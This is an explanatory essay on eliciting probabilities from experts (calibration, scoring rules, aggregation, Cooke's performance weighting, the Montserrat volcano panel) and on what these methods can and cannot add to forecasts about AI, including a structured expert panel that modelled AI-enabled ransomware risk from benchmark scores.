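# Eliciting probabilities from experts, and what expertise adds to forecasts about AI

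## What it means to ask an expert for a probability

Expert elicitation is a set procedure for turning a person's beliefs about something uncertain into probabilities or ranges. Planners and regulators use it when they have to make a decision that the data do not settle. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a one-day workshop in 2014, part of a British government project, where five health specialists estimated how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. No records could supply that number, but the specialists had relevant knowledge, which the workshop was meant to put into a usable form.

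Much of what the public hears about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from asking experts for probabilities. No dataset shows when machines will match people at every task, or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so researchers publish estimates from people who seem well placed to judge. It is often unclear whether those people know much about the exact question.

### Probability as a degree of belief

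An expert who gives a 20% probability to some event before 2050 is reporting a degree of belief, because nobody can rerun those years many times to check the figure, as they could toss a coin many times to check its chance of heads. The usual way to make the idea of a degree of belief precise is through betting. In the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a person's degree of belief in an event is the price at which that person would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For example, someone who would either buy or sell a bet that pays one dollar for 20 cents has a degree of belief of 20%.

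The betting definition also explains why degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Suppose an expert prices a ticket on "before 2050" at 30 cents, a ticket on "in 2050 or later" at 40 cents, and a ticket on "at some time" at 60 cents. A bettor can buy the "at some time" ticket from the expert for 60 cents and sell the expert the other two for 70. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the bettor keeps 10 cents.

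Consistency is a weak demand, though, because consistent beliefs can still be absurd. The definition also assumes that everyone has exactly one fair price for every bet, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person may refuse to bet or find a range of prices acceptable.

### Fixing the event or fixing the probability

An interviewer can name an event and ask for its probability, such as how likely it is that machines will do the work of a truck driver by 2043. Or the interviewer can name a probability and ask for the date, such as the year by which this is 50% likely to have happened. The answer to the second question is a quantile, a value that the expert thinks the truth falls below with the given probability. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016) calls asking for probabilities the classical problem and treats asking for quantiles as its complement.

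An interviewer can ask for quantiles without mentioning percentages. In the workshop method that O'Hagan uses, experts first name a median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below. They then split the range on each side of the median into two equally likely parts, which gives the quartiles.

One expert's probabilities for several dates can be joined into a cumulative curve, which shows how likely an event is to have happened by each year. For example, an expert might think an event is 10% likely by 2032, 50% likely by 2045 and 90% likely by 2090. These answers are three points on a chart with years along the bottom and probability up the side. The line joining them never falls, because anything that has happened by 2032 has also happened by 2045. The line also gives a probability for years the expert didn't mention, such as 2060.

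That extra figure depends partly on how the analyst drew the line. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined how analysts had drawn such lines for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers. They had used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves with two adjustable numbers, which generally cannot pass through three points. Most of the fits were acceptable, but some were very poor. One respondent had given an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that hit every point, the combined result for all respondents hardly changed, so the choice of curve matters mainly when reading one person's forecast.

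In this survey, people asked for probabilities by fixed years gave systematically later forecasts than people asked for dates, although in principle the answers to both questions should trace the same curve.

### Calibration and informativeness

A single probability forecast can hardly be proved wrong. If an expert says 70% and the event doesn't happen, the forecast had still allowed a 30% chance of that. Many forecasts together can be tested. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, call a person calibrated if, over the long run, the share of statements that prove true equals the probability the person gave them. For example, 70% of the events a forecaster calls 70% likely should happen. If only half happen, the forecaster is overconfident, and if 90% happen, the forecaster is underconfident. Quantiles can be tested the same way. Half of the true values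 should fall between a person's quartiles, and only 2% should fall outside the range from the 1% quantile to the 99% quantile.

Measuring calibration takes many answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a forecaster who says 20% where 35% would be right, and 80% where 70% would be right. On a test of 100 questions, she had up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated. An expert who gives one probability about 2060 provides only one data point, which can't be checked until then.

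A forecaster can also be calibrated and useless. In a town where it rains on 40 days out of 100, a forecaster who says 40% every morning is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster says 70% on 50 of the mornings, and it rains on 35 of those days. On the other 50 mornings the second forecaster says 10%, and it rains on 5 of those days. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps people decide which days to carry an umbrella. The second forecaster's predictions are more informative, meaning that they better separate the occasions when the event happens from the occasions when it does not.

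Calibration alone can rank a less accurate forecaster above a more accurate one, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* credits to the philosopher James Joyce. If two of four events happen, a person who gave all four a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated. A person who gave 60% to the two that happened and 40% to the two that didn't is miscalibrated, because both of the 60% forecasts came true, but was closer to the truth on all four events.

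### The Brier score

The Brier score deals with calibration and informativeness together. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure.)

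Its main attraction is that it rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. If she says 70%, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, which is 0.21. If she says 90% to look decisive, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, which is 0.25. Retreating to a cautious 50% also costs her 0.25. In general, someone who believes *q* and says *p* expects a score of

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

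and only the last term is under her control. It vanishes when she says what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the average score over many forecasts into three parts, which Lichtenstein and colleagues set out. The score equals the inherent uncertainty of the events, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for sorting the events well. In the rainy town, the inherent uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The forecaster who always says 40% has no penalty and no credit, and so scores 0.24. The one who varies between 70% and 10% also has no penalty but gets a credit of 0.09, and so scores 0.15.

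A proper scoring rule removes the incentive for experts to misstate their probabilities, but it does not improve the judgement behind them. In one experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, the truth fell outside people's stated ranges just as often in groups that received feedback from a scoring rule as in groups that did not. The rule also needs an outcome, so it cannot score a forecast about 2100 until 2100.

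### Combining several experts

Organisers usually ask more than one expert and want a single figure at the end. Combining the experts' figures is called aggregation, and there is no neutral way to do it. If three experts put an event at 2%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 34% and the median, the middle answer, is 10%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each probability to odds by dividing the chance that the event happens by the chance that it doesn't, which gives 1/49, 1/9 and 9. It then takes the cube root of their product, about 0.27, and converts that back to a probability of about 21%.

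The rules part company further when one expert becomes more extreme:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 90% | 34% | 10% | 21% |
| 0.02%, 10%, 90% | 33% | 10% | 5.5% |
| 0%, 10%, 90% | 33% | 10% | 0% |

A hundredfold change in the lowest forecast barely affects the mean and doesn't affect the median. It has a much larger effect on the geometric mean of odds, which is right if the expert really has grounds for 0.02% and wrong if the figure is a careless way of writing "very unlikely". A single 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%, even if every other expert thinks the event is likely. Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean of odds on the AI survey because many respondents had answered 0% or 100%.

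Averaging dates is worse. In the survey's 2023 round, some respondents gave the year by which they thought there was a 10% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 40 years away, but the mean was about 508,000 years away because a few people typed enormous numbers. Adamczewski used the median for the combined forecast, but rated the choice's impact on the results as high and the confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

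O'Hagan cites a proof that no fixed formula for pooling experts' probabilities can satisfy two consistency requirements that both look reasonable. Some organisers give more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know. Others have the experts talk until they agree on a group judgement. This lets the experts share evidence, but a senior or loud member can dominate the discussion. When forecasts are as far apart as 2% and 90%, the disagreement is the main finding, and any single figure hides it.

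### Overconfidence and anchoring

The best-known demonstration of overconfidence is an experiment that Alpert and Raiffa ran in the 1960s on Harvard Business School students who knew the basics of decision analysis. One group gave 1% and 99% quantiles for a set of uncertain quantities, so 2% of the true values should have fallen outside their ranges. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, 46% did. Another group gave 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles, and 40% of the true values fell outside their ranges, when only 0.2% should have. Alpert and Raiffa then showed other groups their results and exhorted them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" Misses fell from 39% to 23% in two of the groups and from 21% to 9% in another, but these rates were still far too high.

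People also set their ranges too narrow when they had relevant data. In another experiment in the same review, people were given years of past figures for quantities such as the consumer price index and asked to forecast them, and 42% of the true values fell outside their 98% ranges. For 11 of the 14 questions, they could have avoided every miss by using the historical minimum and maximum as their range.

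O'Hagan sees reason for some caution about such results, since experimenters may choose quantities for their surprising answers, which makes sensible people look overconfident. But one of O'Hagan's classroom exercises suggests that the problem is partly how the question is asked. Participants imagined driving a passenger to Heathrow airport. Some first gave a journey time they were 95% sure not to exceed, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" not to exceed. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but people seem to hear any high percentage as "very likely" and answer accordingly.

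Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. O'Hagan traces the idea to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and *Anchoring Revisited* describes the classic experiment. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower, and then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 10 typically answered 25, and those who saw 65 typically answered 45. Later work found the effect in experts as well as novices.

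Anchoring has replicated better than many other psychological effects. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* retested 13 effects with 6,344 people and found that 10 replicated consistently, including anchoring. *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan* used a Japanese version of the African-countries question and found only a weak effect in students and none in online workers. Some of the workers had probably looked up the answer, which nobody can do when asked in what year machines will match people.

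Probabilities are as vulnerable to anchoring as estimates of quantities are. O'Hagan asked course participants how likely it was that the Muslim population of England and Wales exceeded 2 million, and how likely it was that it exceeded 8 million. Those who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities for both. A survey that asks about 2030 before 2100 may therefore get different answers from one that asks about 2100 first.

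The workshop method that O'Hagan favours is meant to limit both biases through the order of questions. Experts first give the lowest and highest values they find plausible, and then a median, so that the median doesn't make the range too narrow. The evidence for this order is mixed. In one experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues report, 8% of the true values fell outside the extreme quantiles when people gave the middle quantiles first, compared with 16% when they gave the extremes first.

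### Knowing the subject and knowing how to express doubt

Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise as knowledge of a domain that leads to "superior, reproducible performance" in that domain's tasks. Stating accurate probabilities is a separate task. Doctors are experts on patients, but *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* observes that they are unlikely to have much training in probability, and the organiser of an elicitation has to plan for that.

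Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether knowing a subject makes people better at judging probabilities in it. They gave psychology graduate students 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both sets, so the sets were equally difficult, and better calibration on psychology would have reflected a better sense of the limits of their knowledge. Their calibration was no better on psychology. The participants were students rather than senior specialists, and the questions had known answers, but the result counts against the hope that years in a field teach people how far to trust their own judgment in it.

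Practice with quick feedback does seem to help. In two studies, weather forecasters gave ranges for the next day's high temperature that should have missed 25% of the time. Their ranges missed 27% of the time in one study and 21% in the other. Such practice doesn't guarantee good results, since another group of weather forecasters in the same review did badly. People who forecast AI decades ahead get no quick feedback.

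Forecasting AI also requires knowledge of several subjects. Whether machines could do a surgeon's work by 2045 depends on machine learning, robotics and what the work involves. The probability that AI causes a catastrophe depends on weapons, institutions and politics as well as the technology. A researcher who trains language models is an expert on only part of each question.

### When no number comes back

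Some people, quite reasonably, do not supply the number the organiser wanted. They do this in several ways:

- They decline the whole survey, which is unit non-response, and the results then describe only the people who were willing to reply.
- They take the survey but skip the question, which is item non-response, and usually leave no reason.
- They choose "don't know", which at least shows that they considered the question and had no figure to offer.
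- They answer "never", which is a forecast, and one that a curve climbing to 100% cannot represent.
- They give a very wide range, such as 5% to 80%, which is what an honest person with no single betting price would say.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* lets experts give bounds on a probability instead of a single value. However, Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, distinguish ordinary lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce, from what they call ignorance, where people do not know the relevant outcomes or mechanisms and cannot meaningfully give even a range.

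Experts can find themselves unable to give a probability even on questions much more ordinary than the future of AI. In *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020), a family doctor and the head of a respiratory programme, both trained for the exercise, gave medians and quantiles for a model of patient care. They were not comfortable giving two of the probabilities, both about how often hospital doctors admit emergency patients. If the organisers had insisted, they would probably have got two numbers, and readers could not have distinguished them from the rest.

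## Weighting experts by how well they answer test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, which are test questions whose answers the organisers can check. It is known as the classical model because its scoring resembles a classical statistical test. Experts who do badly may get no weight. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews 45 panels that used the method, on subjects such as nuclear accidents, flood barriers and volcanoes.

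### How the scoring works

For each question, every expert states a 5% quantile, a median and a 95% quantile. These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the lowest value, 45% between the lowest value and the median, 45% between the median and the highest value, and 5% above the highest value. The analyst counts where the true answers to the seed questions fell and compares the observed shares *s* with the expected shares *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05):

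*I* = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

The sum runs over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds nothing. *I* is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they differ more.

Even a calibrated expert can be unlucky, so the analyst needs to know how large a mismatch luck could produce. If the expert's probabilities are right and the answers to the *N* seed questions are independent of each other, 2*NI* roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a value drawn from this distribution is at least as large as the expert's 2*NI*. A score near zero means that luck is a poor explanation for the mismatch.

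Here are three imaginary experts who each answer ten seed questions:

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | 2*NI* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| Expert C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |

For Expert A, the two outer intervals contribute 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.139, and the two inner ones contribute 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or −0.094. This makes *I* about 0.044. Expert A's score of 0.83 is the highest possible on ten questions, because a perfect match would require a fractional number of answers in each interval. Expert B is overconfident, since six of the ten true answers fell outside the expert's ranges when only one should have. All ten fell inside Expert C's ranges, perhaps because the ranges are too wide, but this lowers the score only slightly,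 since a calibrated expert would have a 35% chance of the same result. Ten questions are therefore enough to detect gross overconfidence but can hardly detect excessive caution.

A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges. The analyst takes an interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and widens it at each end, usually by 10%. The score measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than a flat one over the widened interval. If that interval runs from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The true answer has almost no effect on this score, so experts can raise it just by narrowing their ranges.

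Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Calibration mostly determines the weights because it varies far more between people. If Experts A and B are the only two on the panel and B's information score is twice A's, A's higher calibration score still gives A 99.6% of the weight. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

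Finally, the analyst drops everyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off by trying different values, scoring each resulting combination of the remaining experts' answers on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeping the value that gives the best score. Cooke proved that with a cut-off, experts who answer many seed questions maximise their expected weight by stating their real beliefs, but the proof does not determine where the cut-off should be.

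Cooke argues against scoring each question separately and adding up the scores, as the Brier score does. Someone who gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 tosses gets a Brier score of 0.25 on every toss, whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100. The classical model therefore compares the whole set of correct answers with the frequencies the expert stated.

### The volcano on Montserrat

The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat became active in July 1995, after 400 quiet years. The main danger was pyroclastic flows, avalanches of hot gas and ash that kill almost everyone in their path. About 12,000 people lived on the island, and the scientists monitoring the volcano disagreed about what it would do next. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes how they adopted Cooke's method, the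 first use of a formal elicitation procedure in a volcanic emergency.

In the first weeks of the crisis, the organisers hurriedly wrote a few seed questions to test experts' judgement about volcanic hazards more than their scholarship. For example, they asked what percentage of deaths pyroclastic flows had caused worldwide and what the published cost of a well-known evacuation was.

Cooke and Goossens give the scores for a Montserrat panel of 11 experts, who answered eight seed questions and five others:

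| | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Performance weights | 0.66 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The performance-weighted combination scored almost three times as high, but most of the difference came from its narrower ranges. On eight questions, a calibration score of 0.66 corresponds to counts such as 1, 4, 3 and 0, and a score of 0.53 to counts such as 0, 5, 3 and 0. The difference in calibration could therefore be due to a single answer. The other ten experts had received no weight, so the performance-weighted combination was the same as the best single expert.

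Over the following decade, more than 70 scientists and technical staff took part in elicitations on the island, and nearly all of them answered the seed questions. Under the standard formula, without a cut-off, the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. The analysts could cut that ratio to 27 by calculating the scores as if there had been only a third as many seed questions. Aspinall recommends such adjustments partly because the people who commission a study then find the results easier to accept. In a British study of dam safety, the analysts chose the settings so that at least six of the eleven experts kept some weight. The weights therefore depend on what the organisers will accept as well as on the experts' answers.

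The scientists' forecasts covered the branches of an event tree, a diagram of the ways the eruption could develop. For example, they judged how likely the volcano's growing lava dome was to collapse, and whether the resulting flows would stay in one area or reach the north or west of the island. The analysts used the weights to combine these answers, then fed the combined probabilities, with their uncertainty, into a simulation of where people lived. This gave the chance of any given number of deaths over the next six months. Repeating the simulation with a larger exclusion zone showed how much moving the boundary would reduce the risk.

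The eruption lasted for years, so the forecasts could be checked. In *Risk assessment case history*, Aspinall and Wadge (2015) compared 110 scenario probabilities, typically for the following year, with what happened. Of the 75 that concerned threats to life, 83% had a better Brier score than an uninformed baseline forecast. This is good evidence that the scientists knew something useful, but weaker evidence that the weighting helped, because Aspinall and Wadge do not report how an equal-weight average would have done on the same scenarios.

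### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Performance weights almost always score higher than equal weights on the seed questions themselves. In the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens review, the equal-weight combination had the best score only once. Colson and Cooke examined 33 later studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) and found that performance weights scored higher in 32, typically with a score about 3.4 times as high. Fewer than a third of the individual experts in these studies were statistically accurate, according to Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*.

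This comparison favours performance weights, though. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the score that decides which method wins uses the same formula, and the same seed questions, as the weights. In a fairer test, analysts set the weights using some of the seed questions and score the combined forecast on the rest.

The decision analyst Robert Clemen first raised this problem. He hid one question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but found no significant difference when they extended it to 40.

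Cooke replied that hiding one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often. The two deserve equal weight, so their combined forecast is 50%. Hiding one of the tails makes the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who then gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the hidden tail only a 32% chance. Hiding a head causes the same error in the other direction, so every test is harder for performance weights than it should be.

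Setting the weights from more of the seed questions reduces this problem. Colson and Cooke tried every way of setting the weights from 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the other 20%. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The typical advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4, and performance weights scored from less than half as high as equal weights in one study to over seven times as high in another. A study with ten seed questions also leaves only two for each test.

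Most of this advantage comes from narrower ranges. On the hidden questions, performance-weighted forecasts were on average less well calibrated than equal-weight ones but about twice as informative. A reader who mainly wants to avoid being surprised by a rare event might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Cooke designed the score used in these contests, so other measures are a useful check. In an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, the median of the performance-weighted forecast was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million tests. These tests reused the same few dozen studies many times, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent tests would be. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated panels of eight experts and tested them on new questions with a standard score for quantiles.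 Performance weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the usual optimised cut-off, which left almost all the weight with one or two experts, the result ranged from a 6% reduction in error to a 1% increase. The simulated experts were simpler than real ones, but the result suggests that weighting experts by performance helps more than trying to pick the best one or two.

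In one study, the main questions could eventually be scored as well as the seed questions. Five portfolio managers and risk analysts forecast rents for an investment firm's properties, with 16 published office-rent indices as seed questions. After a year, Cooke and Goossens could score 31 quantities in total. Performance weights had a calibration score of 0.82, compared with 0.005 for equal weights. However, this was about as favourable a test as the method could have, because the seed questions closely resembled the main ones and the forecasts covered a short period.

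### What test questions about AI would need

A seed question is useful only if doing well on it gives reason to trust the expert on the main question. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable, since performance on almanac questions did not predict performance in an expert's own field in studies cited by Cooke and Goossens. Scores on questions from within a field do seem to reflect expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions, for both calibration and information.

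The experts must also not know the answers. This is difficult to ensure in AI, because researchers follow published results closely and can look up any they don't know. Organisers could use results that nobody has published yet, such as a new model's score on a private test, or figures that will appear within months, such as the next official count of firms using AI. They would need at least ten such questions, and preferably more, although *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that each extra question takes up the experts' time. Methods that rely on group discussion save this time but don't test the experts. Adding seed questions can improve accuracy modestly, even when they closely resemble the main questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's weights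 to combine several language models' answers to exam questions, and accuracy rose from 85.85% with five seed questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty.

The answers to AI seed questions are also likely to share a common cause. Suppose ten questions are about how next year's models will score on ten different tests. If progress is faster than most people expected, nearly all the true answers will fall in the upper parts of nearly everyone's ranges. An expert who misjudged only the pace of progress will look wrong on all ten questions, and anyone who happened to expect a fast year will look like an excellent judge of probability. The standard calibration score doesn't account for this because it assumes independent answers. In Calleo's most extreme simulation, the score fell below 0.05 for 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the 5% it should have been. In three real studies, on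 political violence, terrorism and the oil market, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The exact figures depend on how the analyst models the connections between questions.

Adding more questions of the same kind does not solve the problem. By Calleo's formula, if an expert's surprises on every pair of seed questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, then any number of those questions provides no more information than about 15 independent ones. Organisers would do better to mix questions whose answers depend on different causes, such as computing costs, hiring, regulation and robotics, and to spread them over several years.

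Even a good set of short-range questions might not identify the people to trust about distant events. Organisers who want forecasts usually choose seed questions as close as possible to their targets. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices to weight forecasts of future ones, which is reasonable if the same forces keep moving prices. But there are no similar past cases for a question about whether machines will do every job by 2060. Someone can forecast next year's AI test scores well by extending a trend, while the answer for 2060 depends on whether the trend continues, what replaces it if it doesn't, and how governments and firms respond. Because that takes different knowledge, success on short-range questions is weak evidence that someone can forecast distant events.

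Recent work on AI provides a small example of this difficulty. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, wanted to test estimates of cyber risks that nobody can observe directly, so they used a substitute they could check. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and asked a panel of language models to estimate it from the results of other agents. The two leading models they tried were off by about 5 percentage points on average, much better than guessing the mean of the other agents. On one of the three sets of tasks, the error was largest for hidden agents that were better than any the panel had seen. Forecasts about transformative AI are all of this kind, because they concern systems more capable than any that exist.

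Climate scientists have used the method for equally distant targets. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reproduces a question on how much the Greenland ice sheet will have added to sea level by 2100 if the world warms by 5 °C. The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% values in millimetres, and organisers weighted each expert by their answers to seed questions. For ice sheets, at least, physical laws and a long record of measurements connect the seed questions to the target question. Even so, performance weights did slightly worse than equal weights on the hidden seed questions in an ice-sheet panel, one of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke tested.

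The format also causes difficulty for questions about when something will happen. An expert who thinks there is a 10% chance that machines will never match people cannot give a 95% quantile, because they think the chance of it happening by any given date is at most 90%. Organisers would have to ask about quantities that always have a value, such as the share of tasks that machines can do in a given year, or score yes-or-no forecasts in another way, as a monthly panel of AI experts now does.

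Nobody has yet shown that people who forecast AI well over one year also do so over ten. Organisers could start to find out by asking the same people for forecasts one, three and five years ahead and checking whether the best forecasters at one range are also the best at the next. Until such records exist, Cooke and Goossens's advice applies. They recommend that organisers who cannot find relevant seed questions give up on performance weights and aim for something more modest, such as a census that reports the range of views in a field.

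## Estimating AI-enabled cyber risk with a structured panel

In December 2025, researchers led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published nine models that turn AI systems' test scores into estimates of the economic damage from cyber attacks. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change the risk in one model, and used language models as simulated experts for the other eight. To get better answers, they relied on how they asked the questions and on a discussion between two rounds of estimates, rather than weighting experts by their answers to test questions, as Cooke's method does.

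### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

The best-known procedure for a panel is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Each expert works separately and gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates until they settle. Anonymity stops a senior or forceful member from dominating, but the process is slow. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months.

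SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is the workshop method that O'Hagan uses. Experts first write down their own judgements, then discuss them with a facilitator and agree on a single probability distribution. They may still disagree in private, so the facilitator asks them what an impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion could reasonably believe.

Murray and colleagues used the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). The experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group, and then make new estimates alone, which the organisers combine with a formula. Nobody has to agree with the group or change their first answer, so the experts' second estimates still show how much they disagree.

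### From test scores to damage

The experts' model covers ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals lock a firm's data and threaten to publish it unless the firm pays. The expected damage per year is the product of the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts each group makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each successful attempt.

An attack has several steps and fails if any of them fails, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. If there are six steps, and each has an 80% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the attack succeeds 26% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 90%, the attack succeeds 53% of the time. Modest changes in the experts' answers can therefore double the estimated risk.

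The organisers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using figures from governments, police and security companies. Those figures don't show how much an AI system of a given ability would change each factor, so the organisers asked the experts. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tie the question to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The experts suppose that a particular task is the hardest an AI system can solve, and estimate what the factor would be for criminals with full access to that system. They assume that the system solves this task more than nine times out of ten, and all easier tasks as well. Asking about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve relating test score to risk.

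This way, the experts don't have to forecast AI progress, because they only judge what would follow if a system reached a given level. When a better system appears, the organisers can find its place on the curve.

But real systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. One of the team's two benchmarks, BountyBench, consists of real software flaws. The best system for which the team had results found five of them, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in a difficulty ranking of 47. These positions add up to 113. The positions of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as if it could solve those 14. It had actually solved two of them. The experts had judged an imaginary system with much more regular abilities than the real one.

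### One factor through two rounds

One factor the panel estimated was the number of criminal groups, for which the baseline was 10. In the first round, each expert received the risk model, the evidence behind the baseline and descriptions of the benchmark tasks, and estimated this number at five levels of AI ability. Lorenz and Fritz, who reanalysed the panel's answers, report an average estimate of 22 groups at the lowest level and 52 at the highest.

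The organisers then looked for the questions the experts disagreed on most. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, ran an online workshop where the experts compared their reasons. In discussing this factor, the experts noted that AI cannot loosen some of the limits on the number of groups. Each expert then made a second estimate in private, and the median for the highest level of AI was 30.

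The panel's figures of 52 and 30 are not directly comparable, because the first is a mean and the second a median. A better guide is Lorenz and Fritz's measure of spread within the panel, which fell from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second. The experts moved closer together but kept most of their differences, and nobody knows whether their estimates also became more accurate.

To combine the final estimates, the organisers ran a simulation many times. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. This avoids mixing different experts' estimates in a single run, which matters if experts who expect many groups also expect many attempts.

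### The four-step question

For every factor and level of AI, each expert answered four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The more common approach is to fix the confidence level, for example by asking for a range that is 90% likely to contain the truth. But people may not take the percentage literally, as O'Hagan's Heathrow exercise suggested. With the four-step question, experts choose a range that seems natural to them and then say how likely it is to contain the truth.

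The resulting ranges have different confidence levels, so they can't be compared directly. The usual remedy in IDEA is to rescale them to a common level, such as 80%. The analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 80 and divides it by the expert's stated confidence. Here are two imaginary experts estimating the number of criminal groups:

| | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Confidence | Range at 80% |
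|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 12 | 20 | 40 | 60% | 9.3 to 46.7 |
| Expert B | 15 | 20 | 30 | 90% | 15.6 to 28.9 |

The rule is crude and can produce impossible values. Suppose an expert's best guess for a probability is 10%, the lowest plausible value is 2% and the stated confidence is 50%. The rescaled range then starts below zero, and the analyst has to cut it off at zero. The rule also assumes that the stated confidence is accurate. If Expert B's 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time, rescaling shrinks a range that was already too narrow.

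Murray and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's four answers instead of rescaling the ranges. They chose types of curve that rule out impossible values. The method still relies on the experts' stated confidence.

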